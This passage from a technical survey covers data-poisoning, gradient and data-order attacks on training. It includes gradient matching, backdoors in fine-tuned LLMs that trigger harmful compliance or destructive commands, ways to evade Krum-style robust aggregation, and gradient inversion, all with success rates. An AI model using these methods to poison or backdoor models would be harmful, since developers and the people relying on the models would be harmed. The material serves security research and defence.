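| Its gradient at θ = 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| Cosine with the target's gradient | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of both training gradients | (0.1, −1.5) | (−0.1, −1.3) |
| Target's score after training | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The target's score equals θ₁. Before the change, the first update lowers θ₁ because the genuine example outweighs the attacker's. After the change, the first update raises θ₁. Training still fits both examples perfectly, but the model now gives the target the wrong label.

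Geiping and colleagues applied the same idea to a network already trained on clean data. They kept its weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of a small set of images to raise the cosine similarity between the images' summed gradient and the target's gradient. All these images came from the class that they wanted the model to assign to the target. They matched only the direction of the gradients because gradient lengths vary enormously during training. Related attacks start from a malicious gradient and construct data that reproduces it.

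### Results on images

The table shows average success rates. In every case, the developer trained a new network from a random start, so the attacker did not know its initial weights. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Data and network | Images altered | Largest change to a pixel value | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six-layer network | 1% (500) | 32 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% (500) | 16 | 90% |
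| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, separate benchmark | 1% (500) | 8 | 45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% (about 640) | 8 | 80% |

The 90% success rate on CIFAR-10 compares with 43% for MetaPoison. Two older methods, which make poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal features, succeeded less than 4% of the time on the same network. They were designed for fine-tuning, where those features hardly change.

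The attack by Geiping and colleagues was the first targeted attack to work on modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection. Crafting the poison took under four hours on a graphics processor, while they estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days. They also uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to a Google service that trains models without revealing their design. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but it was the top answer in only one.

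### Why matching at one set of weights can work

The developer's network passes through thousands of weight settings that the attacker never sees, so alignment at one setting might not help. It does help in the two-weight model, because an example's gradient lies along its input x whatever the weights. Training changes only the gradient's length and sign, so the cosine between the altered example and the target stays at 0.8 as long as the model's scores for both remain below 1. In a deep network, the gradient's direction also depends on the weights, so alignment can disappear during training.

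Geiping and colleagues proved what happens if it doesn't. A small step against the training gradient changes the attacker's loss by about

−η × (length of the training gradient) × (length of the attacker's gradient) × cosine

If the cosine is positive and the step is small enough, training also lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine stays above some fixed positive number, the attacker's gradient eventually shrinks to zero, though the attacker's loss may still be high when training ends. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent.

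The proof assumes lasting alignment, so Geiping and colleagues measured it by comparing each batch's gradient with the attacker's gradient throughout the training of a ResNet-18. On clean data, the average cosine similarity between the two started positive and turned negative as the network learned the target's true class, but on poisoned data it stayed positive to the end. They also note that a poisoned image altered without limit could become identical to the target, which would align the gradients at every setting of the weights, while smaller changes achieve this only partly.

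The attack succeeded much less often when the developer randomly shifted, cropped and flipped images during training. Many developers do this, and it changes the gradients that the attacker matched. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, the attack succeeded every time without these random changes and 32.5% of the time with them. When the attacker simulated the same changes while crafting the poison, the success rate rose to 91%.

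Gradient matching could also fail when the developer used a different network design. In the benchmark with pixel changes of up to 8, poison made with a ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time on that design, 36% on the fairly similar MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on VGG11, an older design. Poison matched to six models at once, two of each design, worked 49%, 38% and 35% of the time on the same three designs. Gradient matching therefore works best when the attacker's model and training procedure resemble the developer's.

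### Secrets that never appear in the text

Text is harder to adjust than pixels because a word can't be changed by a small amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) replaced each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. They adjusted the weights to match gradients, then drew real tokens from the resulting mixtures.

One poisoning method is meant to help owners of a text collection detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of random tokens and a random response, then adds poisoned text that teaches the model to link the two, although neither appears in the training data. In experiments, less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks did not noticeably change.

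The poison was made using one trained model and tested on others that started from different random weights. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, each of four secrets had a one-token response. The owner checked whether that token was among the model's 20 most likely continuations, which happens by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The reported p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance, was about 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to success on all four secrets. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model and five-token responses, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Chance is an implausible explanation for these results, but they do not show that the model would usually give the secret response as its first choice.

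Bouaziz and colleagues also used poison made with models of three sizes on a model with 135 million parameters, again with four secrets.

| Size of the model used to make the poison | p-value | Secrets among the 10 likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 of 4 |

The last column follows from the p-values. Poison from the largest model worked best, even though that model differed most from the one under attack. But with only four secrets, this is weak evidence of a trend. All the models used the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and nobody has shown that the poison works with a different one.

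The poisoned text was gibberish, and a standard filter for low-quality text caught all of it. Inserting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data was more effective, but a developer could then stop the model from repeating its training text.

### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker who can write openly poisoned examples, each pairing a trigger with the desired behaviour, does not need to match gradients, but the choice of examples still matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on three backdoor tasks, training it to respond to a trigger by refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive computer command or agreeing to harmful requests. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned, even with the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and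 number of poisoned examples held fixed.

An attacker can't try every combination, because nine examples from a pool of 900 can form about 10²¹ sets, and testing each one means fine-tuning a model. A common shortcut is an influence estimate, which predicts how much each example on its own would help the attack. The simplest version takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the attacker's gradient at one set of weights. More elaborate versions, such as TRAK, also correct for curvature. The attacker then picks the examples with the highest scores.

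Adding up individual scores ignores how examples interact. Suppose two similar prompts raise attack success by 20 percentage points each when used alone, but by only 25 when used together. Two different prompts raise it by 10 each alone, but by 40 together. Choosing by individual score would pick the first pair, although the second works better. Muhamed and colleagues saw this on the refusal task. The best set they built by adding one example at a time succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49%, and four copies of the best one reached 0%.

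Their own method, SAILS, scores whole sets of training examples. The researchers fine-tune models on several hundred random sets and measure how well each attack works. They then train a small language model to predict the result from a set's text, use it to rank hundreds of thousands of new sets, and test only a few of the most promising. They add these results to the predictor's training data. SAILS is based on completed fine-tuning runs, whereas influence estimates extrapolate from gradients at one or a few saved versions of the model.

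Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS beat influence methods by an average of 30 percentage points, but in that comparison SAILS had 1,500 fine-tuning runs and the influence methods had only ten. The table gives success rates when each method had 1,500 runs.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
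| Strongest influence method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The lead shrinks to 21 points, and influence estimates do no better on average than random search. In a smaller model, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates let TRAK find sets with higher estimated influence, but the sets' success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

TRAK also misjudged single examples, apart from any interactions between them. Its ranking correlated with their measured effects at 0.52 on the refusal task, 0.23 on the command task and −0.17 on harmful compliance. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that gradients at one checkpoint miss what happens over many epochs of fine-tuning. They also adapted the cosine score from *Witches' Brew* to choose among existing examples. On the command task it reached 47%, compared with an average of 39% for random sets. This is a weaker test of gradient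 matching than the image experiments, because the adapted version could not alter the examples.

SAILS needs no access to the model's weights or gradients. Muhamed and colleagues used it on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. Two poisoned examples among 202 produced the unwanted refusal 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs and 16% for the average pair.

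The selected sets transferred only weakly to other models. On nine models not used in the selection, the best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random sets in 16 of 27 comparisons, and many of the differences were small.

Most of these experiments used full-batch training, which gives the same result every time. When the researchers switched to batches of 32, SAILS still outperformed the influence methods, but success varied widely between runs. Doubling the clean data cut success to 0% on all three tasks under full-batch training. With small batches, the same poisoned examples still succeeded up to 71% of the time in individual runs.

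## Malicious gradients and their translation into data

When a model is too large for one machine, or its data are spread over many users, developers split training between a server and a group of workers. In each round of the usual arrangement, the server sends the current parameters to the workers, averages the gradients they report and takes an SGD step (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017). In a gradient attack, one or more workers report false gradients.

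### One false report can set the average

Suppose three workers report gradients for a single parameter. The two honest workers report 2 and 4, and the attacker wants the average to be −10. The three reports must then add up to −30, so the attacker sends −36. The next SGD step raises the parameter, although both honest gradients would have lowered it. With n workers, an attacker who wants the average to be U sends

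nU − (the sum of the other reports)

The same formula works for a vector of any length. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single attacker can also control any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight, so giving workers unequal weights does not prevent the attack.

The formula uses the other workers' gradients, which the attacker may not see, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the attacker estimates the honest sum as 5 when it is 6, the average comes out at −9.67. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to make the estimate. Dividing the change in the parameters since the last round by the learning rate gives the combined gradient the server used. The attacker subtracts their own contribution and assumes that the other workers will send roughly the same gradients again.

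### How Krum chooses a gradient

The server could pick the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others instead of averaging the reports. This works against one attacker but not against two who cooperate. In the table, five honest workers report values between 8 and 13, and two attackers report −172 and −20.

| Report | Squared distance to all others | Three nearest reports | Squared distance to those three |
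|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33,230 | 9, 10, 12 | 21 |
| 9 | 33,629 | 8, 10, 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 34,042 | 8, 9, 12 | 9 |
| 12 | 34,910 | 9, 10, 13 | 14 |
| 13 | 35,365 | 9, 10, 12 | 26 |
| −20 | 27,742 | 8, 9, 10 | 2,525 |
| −172 | 189,470 | −20, 8, 9 | 88,265 |

The first attacker's extreme value moves the average of all seven reports to −20, which is the value the second attacker sends. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the reports, so the server picks −20.

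Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that ignores distant reports and named it Krum, after a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire. To tolerate f attackers among n workers, the server scores each report by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses the report with the lowest score and discards the rest. With seven workers, two of them attackers, each score covers three neighbours, as in the last column, and Krum picks 10.

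Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. With so few attackers, some of the neighbours used to score a false report must be honest, so the report scores badly if it is far from them. Krum may still pick a false report, but only one close to honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the expected choice points roughly along the true gradient if the honest gradients are accurate enough. With seven workers, two of them attackers, the typical error of an honest gradient has to be below about 14% of the true gradient's length. Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks while the noise usually does not, so this condition eventually fails. The proof therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

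Krum also discards every report but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the m reports with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 3 gives the average of 9, 10 and 12, which is 10.33, and m = 5 gives the honest average, 10.4. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove that it is robust. They measured error as the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients. For 100 workers, including 10 attackers, their bounds put this error between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. The bounds favour Multi-Krum, but because the ranges overlap, they don't show which rule has the better worst case.

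Krum can harm training even when every worker is honest. If each gradient is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of many is close to zero, but Krum has to return 1 or −1. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports a similar problem on handwritten digits. Half of the training images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. With Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes, because gradients from the other eight looked like outliers.

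### Staying within the honest spread

Defences such as Krum rely on harmful gradients looking unusual. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can do as much damage as an unusual gradient. For each parameter, the attackers compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values their own workers would have sent if they were honest. All the corrupted workers then send μ + zσ, where z is small enough for the shift to pass as ordinary noise. The attackers do not need to see anyone else's gradients. In the experiments the workers sent updated parameters, but the same method works with gradients.

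The maximum z depends on the defence. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupted and the server uses the median of each parameter. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers with values more extreme than theirs to make the false value the median. Baruch and colleagues chose the point on a normal distribution that 2 workers in 50 would exceed, which gives z = 1.75. That is too high, because only 26 of the workers are honest and on average only about one of them would exceed it. For two to exceed it, z has to be about 1.43. The experiments mostly used values of 1 or 1.5.

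Krum fails because honest gradients in a large model are far apart, since small differences in every parameter add up. Suppose that 10 of 51 workers are corrupted, that z = 1, and that the noise in each parameter is independent. If each honest gradient has a total noise variance of 1, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2. The squared distance between a false gradient and an honest one is also about 2, with 1 coming from the honest noise and 1 from the shift. But the ten false gradients are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum selects the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. That sum is about 78 for an honest gradient and about 9 × 0 + 30 × 2 = 60 for a false one, so Krum selects a false one.

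Baruch and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with z = 1 and about 20% of 51 workers corrupted. They tested it against plain averaging, Krum, trimmed mean and Bulyan. Trimmed mean averages only the values closest to each parameter's median, and Bulyan applies trimmed mean to a set of reports selected using Krum. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6%.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, approximately |
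|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

When the researchers shifted the values from all the workers by 1σ, accuracy fell to 20.9%. Under Krum, a fifth of the workers therefore had about as much power as the whole group would have had. Averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the attack, reducing the shift to about 0.2σ per round. But averaging does not protect against a single huge false gradient. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who do not know which rule the server uses could have one worker send such a gradient while the others make small shifts.

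Attackers can plant a backdoor in the same way. Baruch and colleagues trained a copy of the model to assign any image with a bright square in its corner to one class, then limited the change in each parameter to 0.2σ. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images under the three defences, compared with 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 52% to 56% under the defences. In a separate test on handwritten digits with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time under averaging too.

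### Exposing small shifts over time

A shift of one standard deviation (1σ) is hard to spot in a single round. But the attackers have to push in the same direction every round, whereas the noise in honest gradients keeps changing direction. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore had each worker report a running average of its gradients, a form of momentum. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, averaging cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to about 0.23 of its original size. A constant shift of 1σ stays the same size, so it is now 4.4 times the standard deviation of the averaged noise. With a coefficient of 0.99, it is 14 times. These figures assume that the true gradient changes slowly compared with the averaging period.

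Attackers can respond by reducing their shift from 1σ to 0.23σ, which keeps it within one standard deviation of the averaged reports. Momentum therefore reduces the harm they can do in each round but does not eliminate it.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some use of history is necessary. For any rule that does not track which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds, such as Krum or trimmed mean, there is a convex problem on which the error stays above a level proportional to δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the lowest curvature.

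Worker momentum works only if the same workers stay corrupted. If attackers could take over different workers in every round, the server could learn nothing from a worker's record, and no algorithm could guarantee convergence. The server therefore has to register participants or otherwise prevent attackers from returning under new names. Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a form of clipping and resisted the attacks known at the time. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) described redesigned attacks that get past this defence.

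### When data can do the work of a false gradient

Many people who can contribute training data cannot submit gradients directly. They can do the same harm as a malicious gradient only if some data produce that gradient. In the model with a single parameter θ, an example with value y gives a slope of θ − y, so an attacker can produce any slope g by choosing y = θ − g.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a much more general result for personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model on their own data and a shared global model links the local ones. Each user contributes two terms to the total loss: their local model's loss on their data and a penalty for its distance from the global model. Each user reports the gradient of their penalty with respect to the global model.

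Suppose every model is a single number and the penalty is half the squared distance. If the global model is ρ, a user with local model θ reports ρ − θ. Training settles where these reports sum to zero, which is the average of the local models. Let two honest users have local models of 0 and 2, fitted to so much data that they hardly move. At ρ = 10 they report 10 and 8, so an attacker who wants the global model to stay there has to report −18. A local model of 28 produces this report, and the attacker obtains that model by supplying plenty of data that fit 28, such as taxi rides priced at €28 per kilometre.

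The proof takes the same two steps, from a gradient to a local model and from a local model to data. It concludes that a gradient attack can drive the global model to a chosen target if and only if some data set can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wishes. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each user's loss is convex and the learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle on a fixed vector.
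- The penalty is the squared distance, the distance or a smoothed version of the distance.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data will, with high probability, get a local model as close as they like to the one they prefer, whatever data others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning and proved that linear and logistic regression satisfy it.

The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker needs, but the amount can be small. For linear regression with the squared penalty, one example is enough, though its values grow with the number of users and may look suspicious. In an experiment with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, ten honest users held a total of 60,000 images. The attacker added 2,000 and made the global model classify each digit as the next one up. Some of these images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack using only valid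 values needed far more images.

The squared penalty does not limit the length of a user's gradient. The gradient attack on the digit classifier failed when the penalty used the unsquared distance, which caps that length.

Because of this equivalence, known limits on defences against false gradients also apply to defences against false data. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average of the honest users' preferred models will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those models. For 10 malicious users among 100, the factor is one ninth.

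Deep networks generally fall outside the theorem. Their losses are not convex, and swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no single set of parameters is preferred. Farhadkhani and colleagues say the theory essentially still applies if a developer freezes every layer except the last. The attacker would then have to create inputs that produce the right values in the frozen layers.

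### Building images from a chosen gradient

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested experimentally whether poisoned images could replace malicious gradients in attacks on neural networks. Their attacker has far more power than most data poisoners. The attacker sees the model's current weights and adds new poison to the batch at every training step. The attacker also knows the optimiser and the server's averaging rule, and has a separate sample of similar data, so the only information the attacker lacks is the clean part of the batch.

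At each step, the attacker first chooses a harmful gradient and then looks for images that would produce it, which is called gradient inversion. Inversion is easy in the two-weight classifier used earlier, where an example with input x and label y has the gradient (score − y)x. At θ = (1, 0), an attacker who wants the gradient (3, −1) can submit x = (3, −1) with label 2. The score is 3, so the gradient is (3 − 2) × (3, −1) = (3, −1).

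Limits on the data make inversion harder. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1 and labels must be 1 or −1, the attacker can use x = (1, −⅓) with label −1. This produces the gradient (2, −⅔), which has the same direction as the target gradient but only two thirds of its length. The result also depends on the current weights. At θ = (0, 0), the same example produces a gradient half as long, so access to the weights at every step is valuable to the attacker.

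In a neural network, the attacker has to search for suitable images. Bouaziz and colleagues computed the poisoned images' gradient, measured its distance from the harmful one, and used Adam to adjust the pixels to reduce that distance. After each adjustment, they clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255. The images did not have to look like anything in particular. Privacy researchers had developed this technique, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct private training images from the gradients that workers report. There, a solution must exist because a real image produced the gradient. A harmful gradient may have no matching image, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and the network under attack had 1.6 million parameters. In gradient matching, by contrast, the attacker crafts the poison once, before the developer's training begins.

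The experiments tested three harmful gradients. Gradient ascent makes the average of the whole batch point opposite to the honest gradient, so training raises the loss. The orthogonal attack makes this average perpendicular to the honest gradient, so training stalls. The third attack is a version of A Little Is Enough that chooses z to move the server's combined gradient as far as possible.

### False gradients and poisoned images on CIFAR-10

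Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for 50 epochs, with four runs for each setting. When the attacker could send false gradients directly, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, with either SGD or Adam. Only 1% of the gradients in each batch had to be false. Adam limits the size of each step but still follows the direction of the averaged gradient, which the attacker controls.

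Multi-Krum gave some protection. The table shows the best validation accuracy for SGD when the server used Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% false gradients.

| Attack with false gradients | 1% false | 5% false | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 65.1% | 63.2% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| Orthogonal | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 41.7% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% |

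Poisoned images were less reliable than malicious gradients. With SGD and plain averaging, the gradient ascent and orthogonal attacks at 1% contamination at most slowed training slightly. Images based on A Little Is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, although every image had valid pixel values. The researchers kept the learning rate that worked best without poison, so the experiment does not show whether a lower rate would have prevented the divergence.

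At 1% contamination, Multi-Krum accepted 92% of the images based on A Little Is Enough and none of those based on the other two attacks. Attacks did not always succeed when their images were accepted, and Multi-Krum made training more robust overall, though it slightly reduced accuracy. At 5% contamination, however, images based on A Little Is Enough still reduced accuracy drastically.

With Adam and plain averaging, none of the three kinds of poisoned image reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to chance, but they slowed its training. The table shows the epoch with the best validation accuracy, followed by that accuracy.

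| Poisoned share of each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) |
| 1% | 5 (66.4%) | 5 (66.4%) | 6 (66.3%) |
| 5% | 7 (66.5%) | 7 (65.3%) | 7 (66.3%) |
| 10% | 19 (63.6%) | 14 (63.9%) | 10 (65.7%) |
| 20% | 34 (61.2%) | 17 (62.5%) | 22 (62.1%) |

At 1% contamination, the delay was one or two epochs. At 20%, gradient ascent made training take more than eight times as long to reach its best accuracy, and that accuracy was about six percentage points lower. For a large model, a delay like that would be expensive even if the final model were usable.

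Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference between the optimisers to Adam's scaling of the averaged gradient, which keeps training from diverging as abruptly as under SGD. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately, for example by limiting the size of SGD's steps. It also cannot fully explain the difference, because false gradients defeated Adam at 1% contamination. Another likely reason is that the images could not reproduce the harmful direction closely enough to overcome the clean examples.

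Adam's resistance did not extend to every network. In small vision transformers trained with an Adam-type optimiser, images based on gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack reduced accuracy to chance once contamination was high enough, while those based on A Little Is Enough only slowed training.

Tighter limits on the poisoned images weakened the attack on SGD. It was most effective when pixels could take any value, less effective when pixel values had to be valid, and least effective when each image had to stay very close to a real one. An attacker who wants to fool a human inspector would face the last of these limits.

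Bouaziz and colleagues call their scenario impractical for now, because few attackers could watch a model's weights and replace their poison at every step.

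## Attacks through data order and random numbers

Some attackers can influence which examples the model trains on first, but cannot alter an example or report a false gradient. Suppose a training set consists of two genuine batches. Batch A has loss ½(θ − 1)² and gradient θ − 1, and batch B has loss (3/2)(θ + 1)² and gradient 3(θ + 1). If SGD starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the value of θ at the end of the epoch depends on which batch comes first.

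| Order | First gradient | θ after one step | Second gradient | θ after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.23 |
| B, then A | 3 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.17 |

The two gradients at θ = 0 add up to 2, so applying both there would give θ = −0.2. Each order ends 0.03 away from that value, because the first step changes the point at which SGD computes the second gradient.

### The order-dependent term

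Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the first and second batch at the starting point, and let h₂ be the curvature of the second batch's loss. The first step moves the parameter by −ηg₁. At the new point, the second batch's gradient is therefore about g₂ − ηh₂g₁. The two steps together give

θ(2) ≈ θ(0) − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁

Only the last term depends on the order. It is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03 when A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03 when B comes first. The formula is exact for quadratic losses.

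Shumailov and colleagues give the same expansion for a longer epoch, with one such term for every pair of batches, equal to the later batch's curvature times the earlier batch's gradient. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 391 batches of 128, or 76,245 pairs. Each of these terms contains η², so order matters less at low learning rates. In the example, the two orders end 0.06 apart after a movement of about 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.01, they would end 0.0006 apart after a movement of about 0.02.

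Random shuffling averages these deviations out, but a fixed order does not, as in the earlier example with two fares. The combined loss of A and B is lowest at θ = −0.5, but θ ends each epoch near −0.62 if A always comes first and near −0.46 if B always does.

### Sorting the data by loss

Finding the most harmful order directly would take a huge number of gradient and curvature calculations. Shumailov and colleagues used the loss instead, since examples with large errors usually have large gradients. Their attacker intercepts the data between storage and the model. During the first epoch, the attacker passes on the batches unchanged, records them and trains a small substitute model on them. From the second epoch on, the attacker ranks the data by the substitute model's loss and supplies it in one of four orders: low to high, high to low, alternating between high and low from the extremes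 inwards, or alternating from the middle outwards. The attacker needs no access to the real model and no advance knowledge of the data.

The attacker can interfere in three ways:

- Reordering changes the sequence of whole batches but not their contents.
- Reshuffling moves examples between batches but still uses each example once per epoch.
- Replacement repeats some examples or batches and leaves out others.

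The table shows test accuracy for reordering and reshuffling, with the range across the four orders.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images in 10 classes | Images in 100 classes | News articles |
| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Small text classifier |
| Optimiser | Adam | SGD, momentum 0.3 | SGD, no momentum |
| No attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordered batches | 78.2% to 79.7% | 51.5% to 54.0% | 90.4% to 91.8% |
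| Reshuffled examples | 26.1% to 31.0% | 18.0% to 31.4% | 56.5% to 89.2% |

These figures come from the best point in each run, which understates the effect of reshuffling on images. All the reshuffled image models did best at the end of the first epoch, when the attacker was only collecting data. In almost all later epochs, they did little better than random guessing. The AGNews figures are less certain, because accuracy on language tasks varied by up to about 15 percentage points between runs. Three of the four reshuffled orders lowered AGNews accuracy by 25 to 34 points, and the fourth lowered it by less than two.

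Reshuffling examples between batches does more harm than reordering whole batches because it can make the batches very different from one another. Suppose four examples have slopes of −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the random batches are (−3, 3) and (−1, 1), both have an average slope of zero, and changing their order achieves little. An attacker who reshuffles the examples can create (−3, −1) and (1, 3), with averages of −2 and 2. With random batches of 128, the spread of the batch averages is about 11 times smaller than the spread of the individual slopes, while sorting the examples by slope before batching preserves most of the spread.

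Reordering whole batches may be even weaker than the table suggests. The attacker saved the batches from the first epoch and replayed them with the same random crops and rotations, which would normally change every epoch. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose from 95.5% to over 99% while test accuracy fell, which suggests the model was memorising a fixed set of pictures. In further experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker drew fresh batches every epoch, and reordering then did almost no harm and sometimes slightly improved accuracy.

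The attacks' success also depends on the learning rate. In the CIFAR-10 runs, Adam's learning rate was 0.1, a hundred times the value that Kingma and Ba recommend. Shumailov and colleagues also tried Adam and SGD with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 32 to 128. They concluded that the attacks work if the learning rate is high enough and the substitute model keeps learning without converging immediately. It is unclear from the main results which optimiser is more vulnerable, because the Adam and SGD runs also differed in data and network.

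A single epoch of interference can have a lasting effect. When the attacker controlled only the tenth epoch of a ResNet-18's training, the worst order put a single class in each batch, and the model was still behind 90 epochs later. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss during that epoch left accuracy about three points lower at epoch 100.

The problem also occurs outside neural networks. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line, which has two parameters, to noisy points. When they sorted the points by error and used them one at a time, the parameters kept oscillating around the best values. Reordering batches of four points did not prevent convergence.

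A later attack that also changes only the data order had a much smaller effect. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A neuron whose input stays negative for all examples receives no gradient through its output, so it can stop learning permanently. The attacker builds a harmful opening sequence one example at a time, trying every unused candidate at each position and keeping the one that most reduces the sum of a layer's weights.

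Li and colleagues picked 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images in this way and placed them first. After five epochs, test accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in the usual order. They ran each setting only once, and a 50-image sequence did less damage than a 20-image one, so part of the difference may be chance. Adding 200 synthetic images to the shuffled training set did more damage, usually cutting accuracy to between 86% and 88%.

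### Genuine examples that imitate poisoned ones

Replacement can plant a backdoor because SGD uses only the average gradient of a batch. Two batches with the same average gradient produce the same update, even if they share no examples. In the model that matches a single number, an example of value y has a slope of θ − y, so at θ = 0 a forged example with the value 5 has a slope of −5. If the genuine examples are 0, 2, 8 and 10, a batch containing 2 and 8 also has an average slope of −5, so the attacker can get the effect of the forgery without using it. But no batch of these examples can reproduce the effect of a forged value of 20, because their average cannot exceed 10.

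*Witches' Brew* altered images until their gradients matched a harmful gradient. Shumailov and colleagues instead searched for unaltered images whose gradients were already close to a harmful one. Their attacker adds a trigger to some training images, computes the gradient that would teach the model to give the chosen label, and sets these images aside. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of unaltered images and supplies the batch with the most similar gradient. An attacker without access to the model computes the gradients on a substitute model.

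They tested this on VGG16, an image network, after ten epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the network assigned the attacker's label to images with the trigger.

| Trigger and access | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag-like pattern, access to the model | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Flag-like pattern, no access | 56% | 49% | 68% |
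| Nine white lines, access to the model | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Nine white lines, no access | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| Ordinary backdoor, with the trigger in the training data | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The paper's main success rates are 91% with access to the model and 68% without it, but they come from different batch sizes. At a batch size of 32, losing access cut success from 91% to 56%, while at 128 it made almost no difference. Success with the flag-like pattern varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points. The white lines, which cover only the top of the image, worked much less well than this pattern, which covers all of it. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about two points of the unattacked model's.

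The malicious batches probably contained only genuine, correctly labelled images, some chosen for their gradients and the rest drawn at random, but the paper is ambiguous. The formula for the search allows only examples from the genuine training set, and Shumailov and colleagues write that they supplied images without the trigger. However, one passage describes combining natural examples with "adversarially-chosen" ones, and it gives these the same symbol as poisoned data. Taken literally, this could mean that some images with the trigger entered training. Even if all the images were genuine, the attack changed more than their order, because it gave the chosen images extra weight in training.

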